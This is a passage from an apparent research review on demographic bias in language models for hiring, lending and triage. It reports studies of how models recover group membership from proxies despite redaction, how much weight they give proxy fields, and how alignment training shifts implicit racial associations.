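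In each of these cases, the effect of hiding the attribute depended on whether recruiters had been penalising the group or making allowances for it. The French trial cannot show what a compulsory rule would do, because such a rule would also cover the firms that refused to take part, where minority candidates had more to gain from anonymity. The effect of redaction on a language model also depends on the model's existing bias. If a model already favours minority candidates, as those in Karvonen and Marks's tests did, effective redaction should lower those candidates' interview rate, so a fall in that rate would not by itself be evidence that the model had started using proxies.

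## Whether models recover group membership from what redaction leaves

Redaction can stop a model from using an applicant's group only if the model cannot work out the group from the rest of the file, and recent tests show that it often can. But a model that can infer the group may not use it in its decisions. It could identify every Malay applicant when asked and still rate them all fairly. And if a decision changes when a group cue such as a hobby changes, that does not show that inferring the group caused the change, because the model could mark down the hobby without connecting it to any group.

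### Singapore résumés without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used the same résumés to test both whether models could recover group membership and what decisions they made. They chose 100 job descriptions from Singapore, none of which required a particular language or ethnicity, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one nameless résumé for each. Every candidate fell slightly short of the job's requirements so that scores could rise or fall.

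They then added a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each résumé got 40 versions of this section, five for each gender in four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and white), which made 4,000 variants. In one version, a Malay man speaks English and Malay, practises the martial art silat and helps with crowd control at Friday prayers. In another, a white woman speaks English, Dutch and French, rides horses and does Pilates. The rest of the résumé stays the same.

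To measure recoverability, Tan and colleagues asked models to name each candidate's gender and ethnicity, and scored the answers with F1. This combines precision, the share of the résumés labelled Malay that really are Malay, with recall, the share of the Malay résumés that the model labelled Malay:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are ten Malay résumés, and a model labels eight résumés Malay, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75 (six of eight), its recall is 0.6 (six of ten) and its F1 is 0.67. Tan and colleagues averaged F1 across groups, so a model that labeled every résumé Chinese would score only 0.10 for ethnicity.

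The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, although they said they could not tell gender in 22.5% of cases.

These scores measure how well models can recover group membership from strong cues when asked to. Tan and colleagues built the variants from stereotypes, and their prompt told the models to guess "based on stereotypes". A real résumé may contain weaker cues, and a model screening applicants may never guess at all.

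To find out which details revealed group membership, they removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities, and finally languages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| **All four** | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| **Languages, activities, volunteering** | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| **Languages, activities** | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
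| **Languages** | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| **None** | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Models could identify ethnicity from a single line listing languages. But the test always removed languages last, so it does not show that deleting that line alone would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra would probably still reveal it. Models inferred gender from several details together, the kind of combined proxy that Yeom and colleagues warned about.

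### What the models did with those details

Tan and colleagues also had 18 models judge the candidates. In the direct comparison, a model was given the same résumé with and without the added section, and chose the better match or declared a tie. Counting a tie as half a win, versions with Chinese details won about 63% of the time across the 100 jobs, against 60% for white, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian details. All four versions did better than the plain résumé, so the models favored the extra section itself. Only the differences between groups, about five points at most, could reflect ethnicity.

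In the other test, a model scored each résumé from 1 to 100 without seeing the others. Tan and colleagues counted how often at least one of a group's five variants got the top score for a job. If the models had ignored the added details, all the variants would have tied and every group's rate would have been 100%. The average rate was about 30%, and the best and worst of the eight groups differed by 6.3 percentage points in the average model.

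Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would appear by chance, so the models' tendency to rank the groups in a similar order is stronger evidence. Their agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), depending on the test and the prompt. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparison, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

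The decisions therefore changed with the cues, but the models may also have treated the cues as qualifications. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests technical skill as well as gender. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for jobs with a balanced workforce but in only four for jobs held mostly by women, so the models may partly have been matching people or hobbies to occupations.

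A stricter check on four of the models used résumés that differed from the original only in the languages line. The Chinese version won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. This rules out hobbies as the explanation. But even if the advertisement does not ask for Mandarin, it could be useful in a country where about 74% of people are Chinese, though perhaps not useful enough to justify the weight the models gave it.

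Asking for a short rationale before the decision did not reliably narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. The average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparison and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring, but the gap narrowed in about as many models as it widened, and neither change in the average was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The results give little support to the paper's suggestion that explanations may amplify bias, but they are a reason for employers not to rely on explanations as a remedy.

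### Gender in ordinary German words

A résumé can also reveal gender through words that few people would think to delete. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and asked them to write résumés in German. They paired every profile with 40 names, ten German and ten Turkish for each gender, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés.

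They then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles. For example, *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) became one combined form. They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender or ethnicity of the deleted name using only weighted word counts, and tested it on profiles not used in training.

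The table gives its accuracy and AUC, which for gender is the chance that it rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be from a man than a random woman's résumé. Guessing would score 0.5 on both.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.521 | 0.540 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
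| **Qwen 3 8B** | 0.670 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| **Qwen 3 14B** | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.566 | 0.579 |

The most revealing word was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. In GPT-4o mini's résumés, the merged form of *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* was a sign that the résumé was a man's. Merging the two words hid which one the model had written, but not that it had chosen a gendered word over the neutral one.

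Ethnicity was much harder to recover from the German résumés than from the Singapore ones because the researchers had included fewer signs of it. The German résumés came from identical profiles with different names attached, so the only other signs of ethnicity were those the writing model added, such as an occasional mention of Turkish as a mother tongue. The result therefore doesn't show that redaction would hide ethnicity in real German résumés, since applicants of Turkish origin may well list Turkish. The word-count classifier might also have missed subtler signs.

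Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions, and they say that recoverability is not direct evidence of discrimination. Their classifier was also trained on résumés labelled by gender, and a screening model would not normally receive those labels. They show that information about gender survives redaction, but not that a screening model detects it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites another study, of nine open-weight models, in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity.

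Models can also infer the wrong group. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three small models to pick a patient's race from sentences in clinical notes that contained only a cue, such as a language or country. Mistral 7B made 21 errors and Qwen2.5 7B made 36, but Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. A screening model that acted on such guesses would treat some people as members of the wrong group. An audit that compared outcomes by applicants' actual race could then understate how much the guesses affected those outcomes.

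### A university in place of a stated race

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, compared the effect of stating race with the effect of a proxy for it. They asked five open-weight models from mid-2024 what interest rate to offer on 197 simulated mortgage applications. One version gave the applicant's race, either Black or white. Another instead gave the applicant's university, either Howard or Brigham Young University (BYU), where less than 1% of students are Black. The applications also listed finances such as income, credit score and existing debt.

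The table shows how much more interest the models charged on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| | Black rather than white | Howard rather than BYU |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 5 | 4 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 32 | 16 |
| **Mistral v0.3** | 14 | 1 |
| **Command R** | 23 | 12 |
| **Command R+** | 16 | 12 |

The average difference was 18 basis points for stated race and 9 for the university. The pattern was less regular when the file contained only a credit score and the group cue. Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less than white applicants, while Mistral and Command R+ reacted more strongly to the university than to stated race.

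The models' decisions clearly changed with the university, but race is not the only possible reason. BYU belongs to the Mormon church and is in Utah, so the two universities differ in religion and region as well as in the racial makeup of their students. Karvonen and Marks's comparison of Howard with nearby Georgetown was better controlled.

Mistral's answers also suggest that it did not treat the university simply as a stand-in for race. In the credit-score version, it charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than white applicants when the prompt cast it as a Black loan officer, and 31 more when cast as a white one. In the university version, it charged Howard graduates more in both roles, by 11 and 21 basis points. If Mistral had treated Howard only as a sign of race, changing the loan officer's race should have reversed that gap too.

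The fall from 18 to 9 basis points is not evidence for or against substitution, because none of the applications stated both a race and a university.

### Which group the models favour

Most audits of hiring models leave the name or a stated group in the file instead of redacting it, but they still show how a model responds to group cues, and in which direction. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of applications to entry-level American jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models decided whether to give each candidate a phone screen.

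| Result | Models, with the gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Favoured white names** | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2.1) |
| **Favoured Black names** | Llama 3.1 8B (3.0), GLM-5.1 (1.6), DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.0), Qwen3.5 397B (1.0), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.7), Gemma 4 31B (0.7), GPT-4o mini (0.6) |
| **Favoured Black names, but not significantly after allowing for 14 tests** | Grok 4.1 Fast (0.4), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.4) |
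| **No significant gap** | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 mini |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers at 108 large American firms. The model gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the candidate with the white name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black name 443 times.

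Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their sample includes only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was the only model that significantly favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models they tested for gender significantly favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. They suggest that changes in alignment training caused the reversal, but they did not test that explanation.

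The direction of the bias can depend on what the model is deciding. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under men's and women's names. The models rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar recommended for a man. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found only the bias in favour of women.

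The wording of the job advertisement also affects models' ratings. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates whose files explicitly stated their race or gender. Black candidates averaged 8.45 and white candidates 7.16 when the advertisements stressed equal opportunity, compared with 6.25 and 6.16 when the advertisements asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

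Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this second result a penalty on non-white candidates, because their scores fell further than those of white candidates. But white candidates still had the lowest average of the four racial groups compared, so the exclusionary wording nearly removed Black candidates' advantage without reversing it. The gender gap did reverse, with women scoring 0.42 points above men when the advertisement used cooperative language and 0.13 points below them when it used words like "competitive" and "decisive".

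A matched-pair test on one kind of advertisement can therefore give a misleading picture of a model. American name audits found that models preferred disadvantaged groups, but in Singapore, models of similar age ranked Malay and Indian candidates below Chinese and white ones.

### Whether the model acts on the group it infers

To show that an inferred group causes a decision, researchers have to alter the inference and see whether the decision changes. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks came closest to showing this with their race edit, which reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges.

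Cook and Kazinnik tried something similar with loans. They found a direction for race in Mistral's activations using pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". When the model read a sentence that named a university, its activations along this direction jumped at the university's name and barely changed elsewhere. They take this as a sign that the model connects the university with race.

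Cook and Kazinnik then pushed each model's activations along its race direction while the model set interest rates. The average size of the difference between the rates for Howard and BYU graduates fell from 16.2 to 7.0 basis points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 12.2 to 9.8 in Command R+. But they had chosen the strength of each push to make the gap as small as possible, and no push was one of the options, so the gap could not have grown. Any push that lowers one group's rates could also close a gap, whatever caused it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gap can be reduced than that inferred race caused it.

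Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a closer link between internal signals and answers, though not in hiring. They compared conversations that contained a demographic cue with neutral ones across five models. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the model's recommendations changed, at up to 0.87, and removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence. This is good evidence that the signal affects recommendations, but it may carry more than group membership. Removing the signal for one attribute while leaving others intact worked only for some models and attributes.

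A cue can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't report any inference. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers varied more with dialect than those of the other two models. The paper concludes that the language itself can affect the answers without any measurable inference about race. This finding fits the "no shift" account but isn't conclusive, because OLMo-2 labelled users as white for nearly every indirect cue, and a model that doesn't name a group may still represent it internally.

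None of these hiring audits compared the same model with and without a guardrail. Tan and colleagues never stated the candidates' ethnicity, and Gao and colleagues never removed the names, so neither could tell whether hiding the group makes other cues count for more. Cook and Kazinnik measured the effect of the university before and after an intervention, but they tuned the intervention to shrink that effect, so they could not have detected an increase.

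## Whether models give group-linked fields more weight than they predict

The audits in Singapore and the United States counted how often a model changed its decision when a cue changed. Whether such a change is a mistake depends partly on which outcome the model is predicting. Blass, Lusk and colleagues (2025), in *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation and 30-Day Outcomes After Admission for Common Gastrointestinal Conditions*, studied about 1.3 million older Americans who had been in hospital. Among patients admitted with gastrointestinal bleeding, those from the most deprived neighbourhoods had 40% higher odds of dying within 30 days than those from the least deprived, after adjusting for race, poverty, other illnesses and the hospital. Neighbourhood did not predict readmission after the same adjustments. A model would therefore be right to give neighbourhood some weight when predicting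 deaths, but not when predicting readmissions.

Some medical tools deliberately give weight to a patient's neighbourhood. The PREVENT equations, which estimate Americans' risk of heart disease, leave out race but include a deprivation index based on zip code. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that including the index lowered estimated risk only for non-Black patients.

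Some of the changes found in audits of emergency triage may be justified in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added sentences about patients' circumstances to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini how urgent each case was. Zhang interprets the shifts as hidden bias, but a nurse might reasonably consider some of the added facts, such as that an uninsured patient had delayed care because of the cost, or that a patient had left hospital within the past two weeks. The shifts are harder to defend where the favourable and unfavourable versions of a fact both moved the score in the same direction. If having a regular doctor makes a case seem less urgent, having none should make it seem more urgent.

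*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls every such change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes without a clinical justification. Adding to the file that an ambulance crew had called ahead changed a third of the ratings from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Most of these changes were towards greater urgency, which may be sound. But adding that the child had private insurance also changed about a fifth of the model's ratings, as did adding that the child had no insurance. In both cases most changes were towards less urgency, although the prompt instructed the model to ignore insurance.

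### An audit with a known answer

In August 2026, Wu and Xiao tested four models on simulated patients, which let them set how much weight each field deserved. Each model played a triage specialist, saw two patients described by six, twelve or eighteen numbers, and picked one to treat first. Two-thirds of the numbers were task fields, with names like "creatinine_marker", that determined a patient's true risk, and the rest were proxies.

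Each patient also belongs to one of two groups, which the prompt never mentions. The proxies correlate with the group, and the researchers control how much the proxies contribute to true risk, from nothing to about a third of its variation. In the main tests, the model first sees 80 example patients with their risk scores, so it has some evidence of how well each field predicts risk.

To measure the proxy effect, Wu and Xiao choose one patient in each pair as the target and generate the target's proxies twice, once for each group. Everything else about the target stays the same, including the random part of each proxy that makes one patient differ from another in the same group. Since the favourable decision in this task is choosing the target, the proxy effect is

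*E* = average over pairs of [Pr(target chosen | *x*, *p*₁) − Pr(target chosen | *x*, *p*₀)]

*p*₁ and *p*₀ are the target's proxies under the two group settings, and *x* is everything else in the prompt. The average covers 99 pairs, and the model gets each pair in both orders so that any tendency to favor the first patient cancels out.

The same calculation gives two references, the first being the effect for a decision-maker who knows the true rule. The second is the effect for a linear regression fitted to the 80 examples the model saw, which is a fairer comparison because 80 examples are too few to reveal the rule exactly. With the strongest proxies, the effect is 27.3 percentage points for the true rule and 23.2 for the regression. Reliance on a proxy is warranted only up to the reference. This standard is purely statistical, and Wu and Xiao stress that it does not make using a proxy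 lawful or fair.

### Reliance that hardly moved

The table gives the proxy effects, in percentage points, for patients described by twelve fields. In these tests, the proxies had medical-sounding names such as "oxidative_stress_ratio".

| What the proxies add to true risk | Regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-max | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.0 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 25.3 | 29.3 |
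| **A little** | 4.0 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| **More** | 13.1 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| **Most** | 23.2 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 29.8 | 31.8 |

Useless proxies moved the models' choices by 21 to 29 points. As the proxies became more predictive, the regression relied on them more, but the models barely changed. Wu and Xiao summarise this by fitting a line for each model,

*E*(model) = *α* + *γ* × *E*(regression)

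where a slope *γ* of 1 would mean that the model adjusted fully. The average slope was 0.05, so a 23-point rise in warranted reliance came with a rise of about one point in the models' reliance. An auditor who tested Sonnet only with the strongest proxies would have found almost exactly the right amount of reliance, although Sonnet relied on useless proxies nearly as much.

The result held when the researchers generated two new sets of patients and examples for DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted somewhat more in a repeat with two answers per prompt, with a slope of 0.28 (interval 0.05 to 0.53). DeepSeek's figures are the least reliable, because it changed its answer in about 41% of the original pairs when the two patients swapped places. Among pairs where the order made no difference, its response to useless proxies fell from 24 points to under 3.

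The size of the effects also depends on the task. Wu and Xiao deliberately included many close decisions. In early trials with Sonnet, they found no measurable proxy effect when the task fields clearly favoured one patient or when the prompt stated the weight of every field. The 20-point effects therefore apply to decisions that the rest of the file doesn't settle.

Part of the problem is that language models are bad at learning a formula from rows of numbers. When the proxies were useless, Sonnet misranked 30% of the pairs after seeing the 80 examples, while the regression misranked 2%. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) found the same weakness in a task with no groups. Giving GPT-4o mini 500 examples instead of ten improved its predictions little or not at all, and renaming the variables changed the size of its errors by as much as 82%. *Is It Still Worth Training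 a Classical Model* (2026) also found that a few examples helped but adding more did little. The models in the triage task mostly had to answer without reasoning first, so a model that could run a regression would probably do much better.

Useless proxies can correlate with risk by chance in 80 examples, which might have led the models to rely on them. To rule this out, Wu and Xiao built examples in which the correlation was exactly zero, and Sonnet's proxy effect was still 22.2 points. They also built examples in which each proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with risk but added almost no predictive information beyond the task fields. Sonnet's effect rose to 34.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the regression. Sonnet may have responded to the correlation without accounting for what the task fields already explained. This can't fully explain the effect, because Sonnet's reliance on the proxies changed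 little in the main test when the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.49.

### Numbers that look like a scale

A simpler explanation is that models treat a high number as a sign of a sicker patient. Wu and Xiao tested this by dividing each useless proxy into quarters and showing the quarter either as a level from 1 to 4 or as an arbitrary two-letter code. Both formats carry the same information, and the model again saw 80 examples. The table gives the proxy effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the differences.

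| | Levels 1 to 4 | Letter codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| **Qwen3.7-max** | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 10.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels than on the letter codes, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Letter codes may not be a remedy, because the researchers tested them only with proxies that had no predictive value. A model that cannot interpret a code might also ignore it when it is predictive.

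This is the "no shift" case, in which misreading a scale is enough to produce a group gap. The link between "oxidative_stress_ratio" and group existed only in the program that generated the patients, not in the prompt. The models had no way to infer a patient's group and no sensitive attribute to avoid, yet switching the patient's group changed who got treated first.

Suppose a hiring form numbers a city's districts from 1 to 4, purely as labels, and a model scores applicants two points higher for each increase of one in the district number. If the district numbers average 1.8 for one group and 2.8 for everyone else, that group will score two points lower on average. Replacing the numbers with letters might close this gap. If a model instead used the district to guess applicants' race, the change should make little difference, unless the model could no longer tell which district was which.

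In Zhang's emergency records, a more realistic case, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same level of urgency. GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of a more serious case, which would favour white patients even if the model never considered race. Zhang's prompts stated each patient's race, so the model did not need to infer it from how the patient arrived. Arrival by ambulance may still deserve some weight, but the audit has no reference for how much.

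### What the names of the fields change

Wu and Xiao also gave the same useless proxies social names, such as "residential_risk_factor" and "occupation_exposure_score". The numbers stayed the same. The table gives the proxy effects with twelve fields, in percentage points.

| | Medical names, no examples | Social names, no examples | Medical names, 80 examples | Social names, 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
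| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 19.7 | −1.0 | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 22.7 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| **Qwen3.7-max** | 20.2 | 11.1 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 22.2 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 17.2 |

Without examples, social names lowered reliance in every model, by 20.7 points for Sonnet and 6.6 for DeepSeek. But in those tests the models were told that higher values mean greater severity, and they had no way to discover that some fields were useless. A careful person given that instruction would probably have counted "oxidative_stress_ratio" too. The tests with examples are better evidence of unwarranted reliance, and in them the social names made much less difference to Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra.

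A model can also give proxies too little weight. When the proxies helped predict risk, the true rule gave an effect of 10.1 points, but Sonnet's effect without examples was −0.5 under social names. Sonnet did not use this predictive information, and an audit that checked only for changed decisions would have given it a perfect result.

Wu and Xiao warn that the drop may reflect both learned caution and the meaning of the field names, although an earlier version of the paper suggested that each company's alignment training had added its own degree of protection. A model might avoid "residential_risk_factor" because it has learned to be careful about where people live, or because an address seems less informative than inflammation about how ill someone is. Some of the names also fit badly with a scale on which higher means sicker, since a high "community_health_index" suggests good health.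 Testing names that are unrelated to both medicine and a person's background would help separate these explanations.

If the drop does come from learned caution, that caution reduced the weight on these proxies, which is the opposite of what substitution predicts. Caution could still push weight onto proxies that look more innocent, but the researchers gave all the proxies social names at once, so there were no medically named proxies left to pick up that weight.

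### Real hospital records

Using real American hospital records of people with diabetes, Wu and Xiao asked Sonnet which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and route of admission. They still wrote the rule for the risk scores themselves and gave the proxies no weight in it. For each target, they compared the insurer and route that the patient would probably have in each of two demographic groups.

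The proxy effect across 1,200 pairs was close to zero, at 0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.9). It was 0.5 points in another 600 pairs with similar risks, so easy choices alone probably don't explain the small effect. But switching the group changed the proxies of only 379 of the 1,200 targets, and moved only 42 of them into or out of the category of patients who pay for themselves or have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

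A second test changed the insurer for every target from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid. For this test, the researchers changed the rule so that having Medicaid or no insurance raised a patient's risk score, and they updated the examples to match. The switch to Medicaid had an effect of 10.4 points under the true rule, 11.3 in the regression and 40.3 in Sonnet. So Sonnet can give an insurer far too much weight, although the examples in this test, unlike those in the first, gave it a reason to use the field. The first test had little chance of revealing a large group gap from the insurer, because a 40-point response in 42 of 1,200 patients would move the average by at most 1.4 points.

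A field that a model overweights creates a large group gap only if the groups differ a lot on it. In the main simulations, the proxies accounted for about 42% of the variation in group membership. In the real diabetes records, eight measures of how much care patients had used accounted for 1.5% of the variation in whether they were Black and 0.7% of the variation in gender. The simulated effects are therefore probably much larger than the same overweighting would produce with administrative records like these. The simulations may be a better guide to résumés that list languages and hobbies, which reveal far more about a person's group.

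## What alignment training does to the role of group membership

Wu and Xiao tested only finished models, so they could not tell whether learned caution made those models rely less on fields with social names. Developers of some open-weight models also publish the base model, the version before alignment training, so researchers can put the same questions to both versions. The results of these comparisons seem to conflict. Alignment strengthened one model's association of the word "black" with guilt and weapons, but in hiring tests on ten pairs of models it increased the advantage of Black applicants.

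### The word "black" as a race and as a colour

Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts to compare Meta's Llama 3 70B with its base version. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed with a stereotype, such as one relating black to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they gave it two words, such as "revolver" and "wallet", and asked it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant words.

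Agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% after. But the share of implicit prompts in which the model paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A model with no preference would do this half the time. Part of the rise may come from greater consistency, since base models often answer such questions almost at random, and a more consistent model will show a weak tendency more strongly.

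To find out how the models read "black", Sun and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether the word "something" referred to race or color. While the model read the question, they replaced its activations for "something" with activations for "black" or "white" that they had saved from an implicit prompt. They then measured how much the probability of each answer changed, averaged over the model's layers:

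race-blind score = Δ*P*(color) − Δ*P*(race)

A positive score suggests that the model interpreted the word as a colour, and a negative one as a race.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| **"Black" and "white"** | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| **The same, with a note to treat them purely as colours** | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| **Names such as DeShawn and Jake** | −0.345 | −0.038 |

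The aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours whether or not the prompt told it to. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores as evidence that it represented both meanings. But the base model scored close to zero even for names, which clearly refer to people, so the saved activations may have had little effect on its answer. A separate test gives their interpretation some support. When the 70B models described their own activations in words, the aligned model gave about 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

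The researchers also tested whether the model's answers depend on how it interprets "black" and "white". They saved the aligned 8B model's activations for these words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the two words as races lowered the share further, to 42.4%.

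This is good evidence that reading "black" as a race changes the pairings. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation that recognizing race switches on safeguards. The aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so its safeguards often failed even on direct questions about stereotypes. The fine-tuning examples also covered workplace discrimination, and may have taught the model to be more careful about race in general.

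The main objection is that "black" and "white" are ambiguous. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced them, the aligned 70B model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, which is a slight bias against white people. When the model was told to treat "black" and "white" purely as colours, it still gave the negative word to "black" 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without that instruction. The headline result may therefore be mostly about colours. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but an employer can learn little from it about how the model would treat an applicant called DeShawn.

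### From associations to decisions

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such associations carry over to decisions. Eight aligned models were given word-pairing tasks on 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". The bias was smaller with African and Arab names and absent with Asian or Hispanic names, which again suggests that the words "black" and "white" themselves contribute to the bias.

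In the decision task, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a job as a secretary and the white candidate for a job as an executive. When GPT-4 did the word-pairing and decision tasks in the same prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in its word-pairing score, which runs from −1 to 1.

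That link probably overstates how well the word test predicts ordinary decisions. Bai and colleagues designed each decision to mirror a word pairing, and GPT-4's answers to the first task may have influenced its answers to the second. The format also forced it to give one person the better role. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. When asked whether female students should study science, it said yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment may amplify bias in comparisons because it often trains models on people's choices between two answers, but they didn't test base models to check this.

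Step-by-step reasoning reduces these associations in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-pairing test for 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. On their scale, 0 means no bias and 1 means that the model paired every word with the stereotyped group.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
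|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, compared with o3** | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is easier to interpret than the OpenAI one, which compares two different models. Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt, and almost none on skin tone, where the test used words such as "dark" and "light" that also have non-racial meanings. It had no significant effect on neutral words such as "cause", which mostly appears in bad contexts, and "restore", which mostly appears in good ones. Apsel and Jones therefore think that reasoning brings in social values learned in training rather than weakening associations in general. The skin-tone result also fits Sun and colleagues' view that those values have little influence when the topic is not recognisably social. Neither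 idea explains why reasoning had so little effect on Gemini.

In hiring, the effect of reasoning was less stable. Karvonen and Marks found that three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they gave only a yes or no and the prompt described Meta as the employer. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included a sentence telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reasoning reduced a bias against Black people in the word tests and a bias in their favour in hiring. This would make sense if reasoning moves answers towards equal treatment.

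### Dialect as a proxy for race

Dialect can reveal a writer's race even when the text doesn't mention it. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested language models by adapting a linguistics method in which people hear the same content in different dialects and describe the speaker. They gave the models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and the models attached more negative traits to the people who wrote in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the same models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt mentioned race directly. This contrast was strongest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

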